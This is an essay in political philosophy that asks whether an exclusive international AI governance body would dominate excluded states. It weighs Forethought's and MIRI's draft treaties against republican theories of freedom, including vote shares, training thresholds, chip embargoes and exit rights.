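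Sean Ingham and Lovett have since proposed another test, which the encyclopedia also describes. If everybody could learn for certain that a powerful person was not the kind who would interfere, and nobody would behave differently in any important way as a result, then people can ignore the power and it does not dominate them. In a traditional patriarchal society, news that a husband was kind might lead employers to offer his wife a job, so he dominates her, whereas in San Francisco the same news would change nothing. An exclusive AI board would probably fail this test, because some ministers would speak more freely and some companies would invest more if every government learned for certain that the board would never punish a critic.

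Critics object that this test still depends on probability, because people ignore a power precisely when they think its use is unlikely enough. If they are right, a board that everyone trusted completely would no longer dominate anyone, and goodwill would be enough for freedom. The critics also describe a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house, when she is too ill and depressed to want to leave. Learning that he is kind would not change anyone's behaviour, but he still seems to dominate her. A country with no AI industry could be in the same position if it has no present wish to train a frontier model but the board could forbid it to.

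Dorothea Gädeke avoids the problem of endless possible coalitions in a different way. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains that for Gädeke a mugger who catches someone alone does not dominate them, because he would lose his power if a passer-by appeared. An attacker does dominate his victim if the structure of society supports his power, as it does when a man attacks a woman in a sexist society. On this account, a chance coalition of governments would not dominate Kenya, but nine governments would if a treaty gave them lasting control over the supply of chips.

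### Bodies that make plans

In his 2026 paper, Pettit revises the reply to Simpson by distinguishing two kinds of collective. A plan-making body can form a judgement about almost any situation that bears on its goal and then decide what to do. A plan-taking team can only carry out ready-made plans for a limited number of situations. His example of a plan-making body is a local council that looks after public safety on the roads, in schools and on the beach. The council hires a plan-taking team of lifesavers, who know what to do if a current sweeps a swimmer out to sea.

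Pettit thinks the people of a democracy are a plan-taking team. The constitution gives them plans for controlling the government, such as voting it out or taking it to court, but no plan for persecuting a particular neighbour. Similarly, the rules of the road enable drivers to work together to avoid collisions but not to attack cyclists, since no rule gives each driver a part to play in an attack.

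Kolodny has objected that the people would not need a plan of their own, because they could stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting for them. Pettit answers that a plan for checking a government does not contain a plan for jointly ceasing to check it, just as drivers who all keep to the rules have no way of deciding together to abandon them. He finds the same mistake in Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century writer who argued that subjects could bring down a despot merely by ceasing to obey. This would work only if each subject had good reason to expect the others to stop as well.

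The point about La Boétie also weakens one possible defence of an exclusive AI body, that outsiders already control it because it needs their compliance. The body might well collapse if every excluded country ignored its rules at once. But unless these countries have some arrangement for acting together, each faces the penalties for disobeying alone.

The governing board of such a body is a plan-making body, since no treaty could list every situation in which it might have to rule on a licence or a country's good standing. Pettit's reply to Simpson therefore answers the charge that a population dominates others when it checks the board by voting or protesting, but not the charge that the board itself dominates.

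It also does little for the founders as checks on one another, because each founder is a government and can decide to lift a check as deliberately as it decided to apply it. Kolodny's argument about lifting the check therefore succeeds against a small group of governments, even if it fails against a whole people.

The founders might try to make the board more like the team of lifesavers. A treaty could say that if a country trains a model above a fixed size without inspection, members will stop selling it chips until inspectors have visited, and that the board may do nothing else. This would leave much less to the board's goodwill, but better algorithms would soon make any fixed size obsolete. Pettit also warns that a plan-taking team can still dominate people. Lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Likewise, even if the treaty fixed the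 penalties, the board would dominate countries if it could decide at will which ones had earned them.

### Inferiority to other people

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) proposes a different account of what is wrong with the kindly master. He thinks republicans conflate the complaint of being ranked below someone with a separate wish to be safe from invasion. In his view, a person can rank below someone who has power over them, who has more power than they do over third parties, or who receives more regard for no good reason.

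Such a ranking requires a real relationship between the people ranked, and it is a wrong only if nothing tempers it. A flight attendant's power over passengers, for example, is tempered because it covers only a few matters and ends when the plane lands. Power is also less objectionable if people can easily escape it. Icardi adds that Kolodny would find no inferiority in Kramer's story of a giant who never uses his strength.

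Kolodny reserves such rankings for natural persons, so neither Kenya nor the AI body could be a party to a complaint of this kind. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) insists that an objection to a social structure must ultimately be some individual's objection on their own behalf. But he also writes that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people. An individual Kenyan could therefore complain of being set beneath the governors and officials who make the body's decisions.

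A Kenyan might also complain that she ranks below ordinary citizens of the founding countries. Kolodny holds that people avoid inferiority to their rulers partly by having as much opportunity as anyone else to influence what the rulers do. Unlike her, an American can vote for a government that appoints a governor to the board, and so has more say than she does over rules that apply to her.

It is less clear whether she has a real relationship with any of these people. Icardi reports that Kolodny requires either some interaction or membership of a common society. A Kenyan diplomat who negotiates with the board would meet this condition, but a farmer who has never heard of it might not. If a body only licensed large training runs, the limited content of its power would also be a tempering factor. Both points would weaken as more of the farmer's life came to depend on AI that the board controlled.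 She could hardly escape its decisions, and it would be natural to say that she and the governors belonged to one society.

Kolodny's account makes the complaint harder to locate but in some respects stronger. Equal influence is much more than a right to challenge decisions, and Forethought's project would come nowhere near providing it, though Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary. On his account, a complaint also does not require interference. He imagines a society in which drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to Black ones. Refusing a lift interferes with no one, but white people still have a power that Black people lack. If he is right, people could have a complaint even if an AI body merely left them out.

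Pettit objects that, on Kolodny's account, the attitude of the powerful could remove the wrong by itself. As he reads Kolodny, a difference in power puts one person beneath another only if the stronger uses or welcomes the power, or if the weaker submits to it. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that, on this account, Nora's problem would be solved without any change in the law if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted having this power. He adds that Nora could also solve it herself by becoming defiant, and could then be to blame if she did not.

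This needs a slight qualification, because Pettit himself reports that being grateful for the kind use of power counts as submission, and that submission is enough to make someone inferior. If Nora remained grateful to Torvald, his goodwill alone would not cure the wrong. The same would be true of ministers who kept thanking the board for their countries' share of the profits.

The officials of an AI body could not solve this problem by leaving their power unused, because they would constantly have to decide on licences. Under Kolodny's theory, they would have to act only for impersonal reasons, answer to the people affected, and perhaps give those people an equal say. Pettit points out that officials might do all this voluntarily, and Kolodny writes that equal influence can rest on people's disposition to respect it. A board could then adopt a policy of giving every country an equal say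 and be free to withdraw it the next year. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, outsiders would have no complaint as long as the policy lasted. But they would have good reason to avoid annoying the board while it decided whether to renew the policy, and the republican account explains why that matters.

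## Would excluded states be under the body's power, or only left out of it?

Premise 1 of the objection is that an exclusive AI body would have power over outsiders. A defender of such a body can deny this. If a few towns build a swimming pool for their own residents, people in the next town miss out on the pool but can still do everything they could do before. They may think it unfair, and Kolodny might say that it ranks them below their neighbours, but on the republican account they are as free as they were. Likewise, a club of countries that keeps its AI to itself might not dominate anyone.

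Pettit's definition of interference offers a way to test this. A body interferes with outsiders if it removes an option they have or attaches a penalty to it, but not if it merely declines to give them a new one. The test needs a baseline, since ending a discount and adding a surcharge can cost a buyer the same amount. A reasonable baseline is what outsiders could make, or buy from willing sellers, if the body did not exist. Premise 1 is about power, so it is enough that the body could remove or penalise such options, even if it never did.

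### Refusing entry

The closest debate among republicans is about immigration. In a 2012 book, Pettit imagined an anarchist who complains that nobody can choose to live outside every state. Pettit replied that every state has to limit who may enter. If a state turns a migrant away under an admissions policy that neither discriminates against nor dominates anyone, he argued, the policy leaves the state no choice about that migrant, so the refusal "should not count as fully voluntary interference". He compared such limits to gravity, which restricts people without subjecting them to anyone's will.

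A defender of an exclusive AI body could use this reply, since any organisation that guards a dangerous technology must limit its membership somehow. But Forethought's project would not meet Pettit's conditions. MacAskill's main reasons for a short list of founders are that a small group can agree faster and that the United States would not accept a more equal arrangement. These reasons depend on what governments are willing to do, not on a natural constraint like gravity. The project could also vote to turn away a country willing to pay and follow the rules, so it would have a choice about each applicant.

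In *The Legitimacy of Border Control*, Sandven (2021) argues that Pettit's reply fails even for states. States may need some border policy, but they could still dominate people by enforcing one. Republicans likewise think that people need a state and that it can still dominate them.

Wealthy states now control migration jointly, often far from their own territory and with other governments' help. The European border agency Frontex publishes risk analyses that predict where migrants will come from. Sandven thinks these states dominate the people whom such analyses single out and whose own governments cannot or will not protect them, but does not conclude that borders dominate everyone. Border guards could in principle stop a Norwegian in Spain, but Norway's diplomats would take up the case. Someone from the Horn of Africa whom Libyan guards stop on the way to Europe has no such help, and the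 European governments behind the policy avoid legal responsibility for that person's rights.

An AI body's power would probably also be uneven. It would most affect countries that the body watched closely and that had no powerful ally to speak for them. China could retaliate if the body treated it badly, whereas Kenya could do very little.

Other republicans draw weaker conclusions about borders from non-domination. *New Publication*, the Hungarian university ELTE's summary of a 2023 article, presents the ideal as supporting border controls about as strongly as it opposes them. The article makes two exceptions: states must admit refugees, and all migrants must be able to contest decisions about their own admission. Even on this view, which is fairly permissive about exclusion, a country that the AI project turned away should be able to challenge the refusal, but Forethought's draft treaty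 gives it no way to do so.

The comparison with borders also understates an AI body's power over excluded states in one respect. Forethought's project would shut states out and also tell them what they may build at home, which a country that turns migrants away does not usually do.

### The training ban

A country in good standing would receive a share of the project's profits, among other things, as long as it did not train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. A country that trained one anyway would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade, including trade it has today. The benefits alone would be an offer, because a government that preferred to train its own model could turn them down and be no worse off than before. The embargo is interference by Pettit's definition, because the project would replace the option of training a frontier model while trading as usual with that of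 training one under an embargo.

The promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty is a stranger benefit than the others on the list. It gives countries nothing new, because they already have a right under international law not to be attacked. If the promise lapses when a country loses good standing, as one reading of the draft implies, the project would be using the prospect of an attack as an incentive, perhaps unintentionally.

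At first the ban would take little away from most countries, because they could not train such a model anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, reports in its *Summary* (2026) that developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Forethought's threshold is a hundred times higher.

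However, the project could lower the threshold as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the project lowered its threshold at that rate to keep banning models of the same ability, the limit after five years would be 10²⁷ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about that much to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. A rule that at first affected a handful of companies would by then affect many governments and some universities.

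Training a huge AI model is not one of the basic liberties that Pettit cares most about, and banning a country from doing it does not put that country in the position of a slave. Countries accept limits on enriching uranium without thinking themselves enslaved. The ban matters more because the penalty for breaking it extends to activities unrelated to training, and because the project itself would decide who had broken it.

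### Trade and chips

Under Forethought's draft, only members could buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 or anything better. A country that complied with every rule but did not join would still lose access to them. This would change little for some countries, since the United States already restricts exports of such chips to dozens of countries, but others can now buy them freely.

When governments forbid a willing company to sell chips to a willing buyer, they remove an option from both. A defender might reply that nobody has a right to be sold a chip, but a company that declines to sell only withholds its own product. The project might also reach beyond its own members. Among the advantages for the United States, Forethought lists commitments from non-member countries not to supply countries that are out of good standing. A country with no quarrel with Kenya could then have promised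 the project not to supply it. The founders would be acting through another country's officials, much as European governments do in Libya.

If other countries were free to build their own models, the project could reasonably treat access to its models as a gift, because those models would not exist without it. But MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while. During that time, the project would be refusing to share its models while also stopping anyone else from building a substitute.

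A defender could argue that without the project, outsiders might not have been able to buy comparable models from anyone, since MacAskill expects the United States to dominate AI in any case. Outsiders would then only have exchanged one dominating power for another, perhaps a milder one. That bears on whether they should prefer the project, but does not show that it would leave them free.

The loss of AI-related trade would also grow. When AI can do essentially every economically useful task, which is how MacAskill defines AGI, nearly every product will be related to AI. A sanction that at first covered chips and software could then become an embargo on almost everything, without any change to the treaty's wording.

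Even a real gift can later give the giver power over the recipient. Suppose Kenya runs its hospitals, courts and tax offices on the project's models for ten years and stops training people to do the work without them. If the project then cut off access, Kenya would be worse off than if it had never had the models. The gift gave Kenya a new option at first, but after ten years the project's ability to withdraw it would give the project power over everything Kenya had built on it. A government that foresaw this could keep its old systems running, but few would pay to do so indefinitely.

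### Measures against non-parties in the MIRI drafts

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, want nearly the opposite of what MacAskill wants. Their draft agreement would stop everyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades. No party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP unless the agreement's technical body made an exception. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Parties would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

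States that did not sign would face several restrictions.

- Only parties could own or operate AI chips and factories that might contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- Sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties would have a "presumption of denial".
- Parties would need authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better.

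The last item is broad. Manufacturers introduced 28-nanometre chips more than a decade ago, and phones, cars and ordinary computers contain chips at least that advanced. A non-party would depend on the agreement's technical body for much of its electronics, although the body might well approve most sales. But the draft would let non-parties rent monitored AI chips remotely from signatories, at least at first.

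In a post about non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team writes, "Remaining outside the agreement should be economically costly." The post also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties and restricting their supplies of raw materials. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest. Some of the incentives MIRI offers are real gifts, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries. But Scher and colleagues also count it as an incentive that parties can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". A "protective response" could be an attack, so this incentive is an exemption from a threat.

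The rules on these responses, called Protective Actions, apply to parties and non-parties alike. Any party could act if it had credible evidence that a state was trying to develop superintelligence or intended to do so imminently. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage AI systems, seize chips or destroy facilities by military force.

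The draft places serious limits on this power. Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting party must publicly state its target and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. These limits would matter a great deal if somebody could enforce them on an outsider's behalf.

The Executive Council would review each action, but its decisions require consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre in a non-party country by mistake, the Council could apparently find it at fault only if the United States agreed. That country could not bring a complaint, because only parties may raise a dispute, even about the misuse of Protective Actions. It also could not count on help from a friendly party, because parties would promise not to retaliate for one another's measured Protective Actions. A parallel draft on the website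 of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds one check in its *Article XII*, which would require the Council to report on its reviews to a conference of all the parties. But non-parties would have no place at the conference, and *Article I* of the same draft also denies them chips.

MIRI appeals to self-defence. If superintelligence built by present methods would probably kill everyone, a country that builds it is threatening every other country, and freedom does not include a right to do that. Republicans can accept this, as they accept laws against building bombs at home. If the body had only the power to stop a state from endangering the rest of the world, it would take away nothing the state was entitled to.

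However, the draft gives the coalition more power than this. It would treat unauthorised AI development above the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer was trying to do. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 existing models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. A government that trained another one to translate local languages would have to persuade a foreign power that the model was harmless, with no procedure for doing so. MIRI could answer that the limit has to be crude because nobody can reliably predict which large models will be dangerous. That is a good reason for a crude limit, but not for denying a hearing to a country accused of breaking it.

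The MIRI draft is better for outsiders than Forethought's plan in one important way, because it would also restrain the leading countries. An American company would face the same training limit as a Kenyan one. Under Forethought's plan, the founders would ask others to give up frontier training while continuing it themselves, and their lead could eventually give them far more power than any trade clause.

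### The capability gap

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion to the proposal, describes how this might happen. If AI sped up AI research enough, the first project to build AGI could soon have superintelligence and a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Forethought speculates that the project might, for example, automate more than 99 percent of the economy, rapidly build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and seize the resources of space. It would then in effect be a world government. It might hand some power back, for instance by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice".

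None of this is certain. Forethought thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but also considers a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The size of the gap would depend on how fast and how long AI improved, and on how much the project could do on its own.

If the project could disarm Kenya at will, it would have the power to interfere in nearly every choice Kenyans make, which is all premise 1 requires. This is so even though the swimming pool defence seems to apply, since a superintelligence in Texas does not by itself take anything away from Kenya. The project could leave Kenya entirely alone, imposing no licences, sanctions or trade rules, and still be in the position of the kindly master.

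When the founders sign the treaty, they will not yet have this power, so on Pettit's view outsiders will have a reason to worry but cannot yet complain of being dominated. Once the gap has opened, outsiders will have that complaint, but they may no longer be able to do anything about the domination.

Forethought recommends that outsiders receive major benefits and "credible reassurances" that the project will not violate their sovereignty later, partly because frightened countries might steal model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. A promise is usually credible because breaking it has consequences, such as a lawsuit, the loss of allies or retaliation, but these would do little to deter a project that could disarm every army.

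The founders could write the promise into the constitution that governs the AI's behaviour, but Forethought expects that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over changes to that constitution. The kill switches and divided weights might restrain the project even after an intelligence explosion, but only founders would hold them, so everyone else would depend on the winners' willingness to keep the promise.

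Outsiders might have more leverage before the gap opened. Forethought suggests that countries could threaten war, or withhold parts essential to making chips, until the leading country shared its model weights. It says this is less likely to work against a group of governments, which would have more military and economic power than one country and might include the whole chip supply chain. The coalition is supposed to protect its smaller members from the United States, and it might, but it would also make all nine harder for anyone else to resist.

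Forethought nevertheless thinks that widening the coalition to the whole world would matter much less than avoiding a dictatorship. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is only about one. This compares how many moral outlooks might influence the future. If we instead count the people living under a power they do not control, the coalition would still leave out more than 7 billion. A dictatorship would be worse, but by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

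### Counting votes

These powers dominate outsiders only if outsiders do not control them, which is premise 2. People can control an institution in several ways, but voting is the easiest to measure, and Forethought gives enough figures for some calculations.

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary decision even if all other countries voted against it. On these decisions, every other country, including the other eight founders, would be what voting theory calls a dummy, a voter who can never change the result.

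Some of these ordinary decisions would matter to outsiders. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include changing the training threshold or licensing a particular training run. On the plainest reading, then, the United States alone could lower the limit on what everyone else may train and refuse a licence to anyone who wanted to exceed it.

If every share carried a vote and governments bought all the shares on sale, the founders' 67 percent would clear the two-thirds threshold for major decisions by only a third of a percentage point. Outsiders would therefore have some influence when the founders disagreed. Forethought does not divide the 15 percent among the eight smaller founders, but if they had equal shares, each would hold 1.875 percent. If one of them voted no, the other founders would have 65.1 percent and would need about 1.5 points from outsiders, who could block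 the decision if they all voted no too.

A single outsider would have very little voting power. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group were in good standing, each would get 5 ÷ 184, or about 0.027 percent, from the half of the reserved equity that the project divides equally. Kenya, with about 57 million of the roughly 7.5 billion people outside the founding countries, would get another 0.038 percent from the half divided by population, for a total of 0.065 percent. It could change a major decision only if the other votes in favour came to between about 66.60 and 66.67 percent. Even India would get only about 1 percent. The 54 African members of the UN, voting together, would have about 2.5 percent, which could be decisive if one small founder dissented.

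All this assumes that the reserved equity carries votes. The draft explicitly denies votes only to companies and individuals, but it also treats influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the reserved equity may not carry them. The result also depends on who has bought the shares on sale, because companies do not vote and the project would sell the shares in stages. The table gives each group's share of the votes that could be cast.

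| Assumption | United States | All nine founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved equity votes; governments buy all shares on sale | 52% | 67% | 33% |
| Reserved equity does not vote; governments buy all shares on sale | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Reserved equity votes; shares on sale are unsold or belong to companies | 67.5% | 87% | 13% |
| Reserved equity does not vote; shares on sale are unsold or belong to companies | 77.6% | 100% | 0% |

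In the last two cases, the United States alone would have more than two thirds of the votes. One of these cases would occur on the project's first day, before it had sold any shares to new members. Under the draft treaty's rule, the United States could then make every major decision alone, such as declaring a country out of good standing or rewriting the treaty. MacAskill wants meaningful limits on American power in major decisions, so this is presumably an oversight. The draft could prevent this control by counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total. The main proposal prevents it by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight.

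A seat on the board of governors would at least let a country hear the arguments and make its own. Seats go to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, and reserved equity presumably doesn't count, since nobody pays for it. If a seat takes more than 1 percent of all the equity, the 23 percent on sale could give seats to at most 22 countries outside the founding group. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, about a third of the Kenyan government's annual spending. Even New Zealand, a founder, would hold only about 0.2 percent, too little for a seat, if the smaller founders divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies.

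Outsiders could still try to persuade the founders. Under the main proposal, any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, so a country at risk of losing its good standing might seek the support of four. Canada or the Netherlands might well take up its case. But the country could not require them to, and on the training threshold even the support of all eight smaller founders would not be enough.

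## Who should control an international body, and is a right to join or leave enough?

Premise 2 of the objection is that outsiders do not control the power an exclusive body has over them. Under Forethought's plan, most countries would have almost no votes, but a defender could ask why they should have any. Many international bodies affect countries that have no say in them, and few people think Mongolia should help run the European Central Bank. Anyone who relies on premise 2 therefore needs a view about who should control such a body and whether being free to join or leave gives countries enough control.

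In his 2010 essay on international institutions, Pettit proposed that a body above the state is legitimate if representative states control it equally and effectively. A state is representative if its own people effectively control it. A government that may address the board but can never change a decision has no effective control. One that can change a decision only when a much stronger member agrees has some control but not an equal share.

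In his 2016 essay, Pettit says this control should protect each people's "sovereign liberties", the choices it should be able to make without outsiders' permission, much as a person has basic liberties. A choice counts only if every people can have it at the same time, which rules out invading a neighbour or one-sidedly adding to a global harm such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. States would have to agree on the list of liberties through long argument and compromise.

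If training a frontier model endangers everyone, no country has a sovereign liberty to do it, including the United States, and Kenya has no complaint about a rule against it. The founders of Forethought's project, who would go on training such models, could reply that none of them would be acting alone, since they would share the project and its safeguards. This would be a good reply if everyone subject to the ban had a share in the project.

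### Which states should have a share?

Pettit calls the question of who should share control the membership problem. Although he ultimately cares about individuals, he would have states share control rather than all individuals, because people can act together reliably for years only through organisations, and states already govern almost everyone. He thinks states are here to stay, because a state that dissolved itself would only allow another to take over its territory.

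Pettit does not want all states to share control equally, because some are oppressive and others cannot provide even basic services. Giving such a government a vote may do nothing for its people and could help it hurt them. He thinks dominating a state is bad because its citizens then no longer fully control it, not because it is bad in itself. If the citizens had no control to begin with, outsiders take none from them, so dominating an unrepresentative state may not be wrong in itself. In 2010 he wrote that people may applaud some exercises of dominating control over states that fail to serve their inhabitants.

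The Chinese government could not complain on its own behalf that an AI body dominated it, which helps anyone who wants to keep authoritarian governments out. A defender of exclusion could add that giving that government votes would not give the Chinese people control. But the Chinese people would still have a complaint, because Pettit later made clear that every people has a claim against outside domination, however its state is organised.

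The argument gives little support to Forethought's list of founders, however. The list omits France, India, Brazil and Botswana, which are all democracies. India alone has nearly twice as many people as the nine founders together. The plan even excludes Taiwan, which has a representative government, to attract China, which does not. The founders' intelligence ties and their place in the chip supply chain have nothing to do with whether a government represents its people.

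Pettit's standard could admit still more states. According to *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016), he allows that a government may represent its people in two ways. It may respond to them through elections and other controls, or it may be competent and not oppressive, so that its decisions fairly indicate what they would want even though they cannot vote it out. The second way is open to abuse, since most autocrats would claim to govern like this. Even without it, dozens of democracies would qualify for an equal share of control and would not get one.

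### People under unrepresentative governments

Gädeke argues that Pettit is wrong to exclude even the other states, and starts from Pettit's own theory of how groups think, which grew out of a puzzle about voting. Suppose three ministers have to decide whether to ban an AI model.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would danger justify a ban? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
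| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but the majority holds that the model is dangerous, that danger would justify a ban, and that there should be no ban. To act sensibly, the cabinet needs some way to notice the contradiction and revise one of its answers. Whichever answer it revises, it will hold a view that most of its members reject. Pettit and Christian List conclude that a group can have a mind of its own, even though it consists only of its members and the way they reason together.

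Gädeke concludes that outsiders can dominate people either individually or in what they can do only as a group, such as setting up a free health service. A country's citizens could all be secure in their private plans and still be unable to plan together without wondering what a foreign board would accept.

Pettit's theory does not require every member of a group to vote, and a passive member may count as long as they could protest or leave. Citizens usually cannot leave, so whether they count depends more on their being able to protest, which a dictator may prevent. One might then doubt that a dictator's subjects reason together at all. But they keep what Gädeke calls constitutive power, the power to take over the state's institutions and make them their own. Pettit grants that people under a usurper retain something like this power.

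In Gädeke's example, a brutal dictator rules a small country that a far stronger neighbour dominates. Young guerrillas overthrow him and start building a free state, but the neighbour is still far stronger, so they can build only what it will tolerate. The people lacked the power to constitute themselves as they wished before the revolution, and they still lack it afterwards. Gädeke thinks something similar happens when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can demand that a state restructure its institutions in return for a loan it urgently needs. The state's citizens can protest, but they have no means of controlling the IMF.

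An AI body could do the same. Suppose the project declares a dictatorship out of good standing in 2031, and the people overthrow the dictator in 2034. The new government inherits the embargo and has to ask the board to lift it. The board could base its decision on the new constitution, or on which countries the new government befriends. On Pettit's view, the embargo might not have wronged the people as a group until the revolution, but Gädeke can explain why it threatened them all along.

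Pettit also argues that dominating an oppressive state can free its people from worse domination at home. Gädeke answers first that even an oppressive government may do things on its people's behalf, such as keeping the currency stable, and that outside pressure often strengthens the local elite. This depends on the case, since sanctions on some governments probably do reduce oppression.

Her next, more general answer is that somebody has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harm. If the powerful state judges this alone, it is already dominating the weaker one, whatever it decides, because its power remains unchecked even when it has a good moral reason. She also thinks the argument treats domination as something a state can use for one task and then stop. Interference can work like that, but domination is a lasting relation, and its effects are harder to predict. Shared institutions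 could authorise interference in an oppressive state without leaving anyone free to interfere at will.

Gädeke concludes that the international order should recognise every state as a member. Her argument establishes that a body could wrong the Chinese or Saudi people by shutting their country out, but it is less clear that giving their governments votes is the remedy. A dictator with a vote on which models the project deploys might use it to obtain better surveillance tools, and his people would then be less able to overthrow him. Pettit had this sort of danger in mind when he wrote that it "would be madness" to make the independence of oppressive states an ideal. Gädeke wants to link international bodies to people as well as to governments, through panels of citizens and ways for individuals to contest decisions. An AI body could adopt these and still keep dictators from voting on some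 questions, as long as the founders did not alone decide who was a dictator.

In practice the two are closer than this suggests, because Pettit also gives reasons for admitting imperfect states. Governments that endorse principles abroad may come under pressure to respect them at home, and their citizens can appeal to the international bodies that those governments have promised to respect. Pettit adds that almost every state claims to speak for its people, even if only hypocritically. Others can hold it to that claim, and it loses influence if it is plainly indifferent. Gädeke objects that these are pragmatic reasons, which members could drop whenever admitting a state stopped being useful. Actual AI coalitions already seem to choose partners by usefulness. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, probably without first being asked whether their people controlled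 them.

### Consent, entry and exit

A defender might say that outsiders need no share of control if nobody forces them to take part. The democratic theorist Thomas Christiano has developed the fullest version of this view. He thinks international bodies should rest mainly on agreements among states rather than majority votes, which would let some states bind others against their will. José Luis Martí describes Christiano's model as a fair democratic association of states. Under this model, democratic states keep their autonomy and remain the main legitimate actors, but their sovereignty depends on pursuing certain aims that morality requires of everyone.

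*Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, by David Álvarez, describes how authority in this model is supposed to pass from the claims of individuals in a deeply interdependent world to international bodies, through the consent of their states. Álvarez thinks Christiano underrates the limits that international legitimacy places on national democracies. For example, the voters of nine founding countries could freely agree to keep most of the gains from AGI. The agreement would be democratic within each country, but people elsewhere would have had no part in it.

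Christiano does not think that just any agreement will do, because bargaining between strong and weak states can be unfair. He has tried to work out how much power each side should have in a negotiation. The international lawyer Samantha Besson, who also defends democratic state consent, requires that consent be free, fair and informed, and that it respect basic political equality.

Pettit bases legitimacy on control, which must last as long as a body holds power, rather than on consent given at one time. In the 2010 essay he argues that a right to leave is hollow if others can penalise a state for using it. Freedom to join is not enough either, because a state that joined freely may still be left suffering for a past mistake, just as a man who freely sold himself into slavery would still be a slave.

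Suppose Forethought's project offers Kenya good standing, but will impose an embargo if Kenya trains a large model instead. Besson's conditions help test whether Kenya's acceptance would mean much. It would not be wholly free, because the project would have created the penalty for going its own way. It would hardly be fair, because Kenya would be negotiating with a group that included most of its potential suppliers. It also could not be well informed, because nobody knows what AGI will be able to do and the project could later change the training threshold.

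Kenya would also fail Pettit's straight-talk test, his version of the eyeball test for peoples. On this test, peoples are free in relation to one another when their representatives can deal plainly, so that nobody has to plead and nobody is entitled to give orders. The test allows hard bargaining. A Kenyan negotiator could hold out for a larger share of the profits and still pass, but would fail if they kept quiet about the project's faults because the board was about to vote on Kenya's standing.

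A defender can draw on Christiano to argue that preventing a catastrophe is surely an aim that morality requires of everyone, so a state that refused to stop dangerous training could not appeal to sovereignty. That seems right, and it means that a safety rule does not need every state's consent. But the argument would justify only the safety rule, because no one is morally required to help nine countries keep a monopoly on the most valuable technology in the world.

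The more a country would lose by leaving an arrangement, the less its right to leave protects it. If leaving would cost a country an amount *L*, it will put up with any new demand that costs less than *L*. Suppose that leaving would cost Kenya its AI-related trade, which makes up 2 percent of its national income when it signs. The body can then impose demands that cost up to 2 percent of national income before Kenya would rather leave. If the trade grows to 30 percent in ten years, so does the limit on demands. A body that can add its own penalties for leaving can also raise *L* whenever it likes.

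However, a right to leave is very valuable when *L* is close to zero. The drinker who can recover his keys on a day's notice is not at his partner's mercy. Pettit's argument therefore applies to arrangements that become hard to leave, not to consent to inspections that a country can easily end. An AI body would probably become hard to leave, even if its founders never intended it.

Could a treaty be kept easy to leave? Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers exit in some detail, mostly from the signatories' point of view. Finke imagines that China and NATO members agree to cap the computing power of training runs, much as MIRI's draft does. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In the meantime, a party could withdraw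 on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could leave in time to stay ahead. The withdrawal clause exists largely to protect members' lead over outsiders, and Finke would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause can generally withdraw only if all the parties consent, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. There is also a narrow exception for unforeseen and fundamental changes of circumstances.

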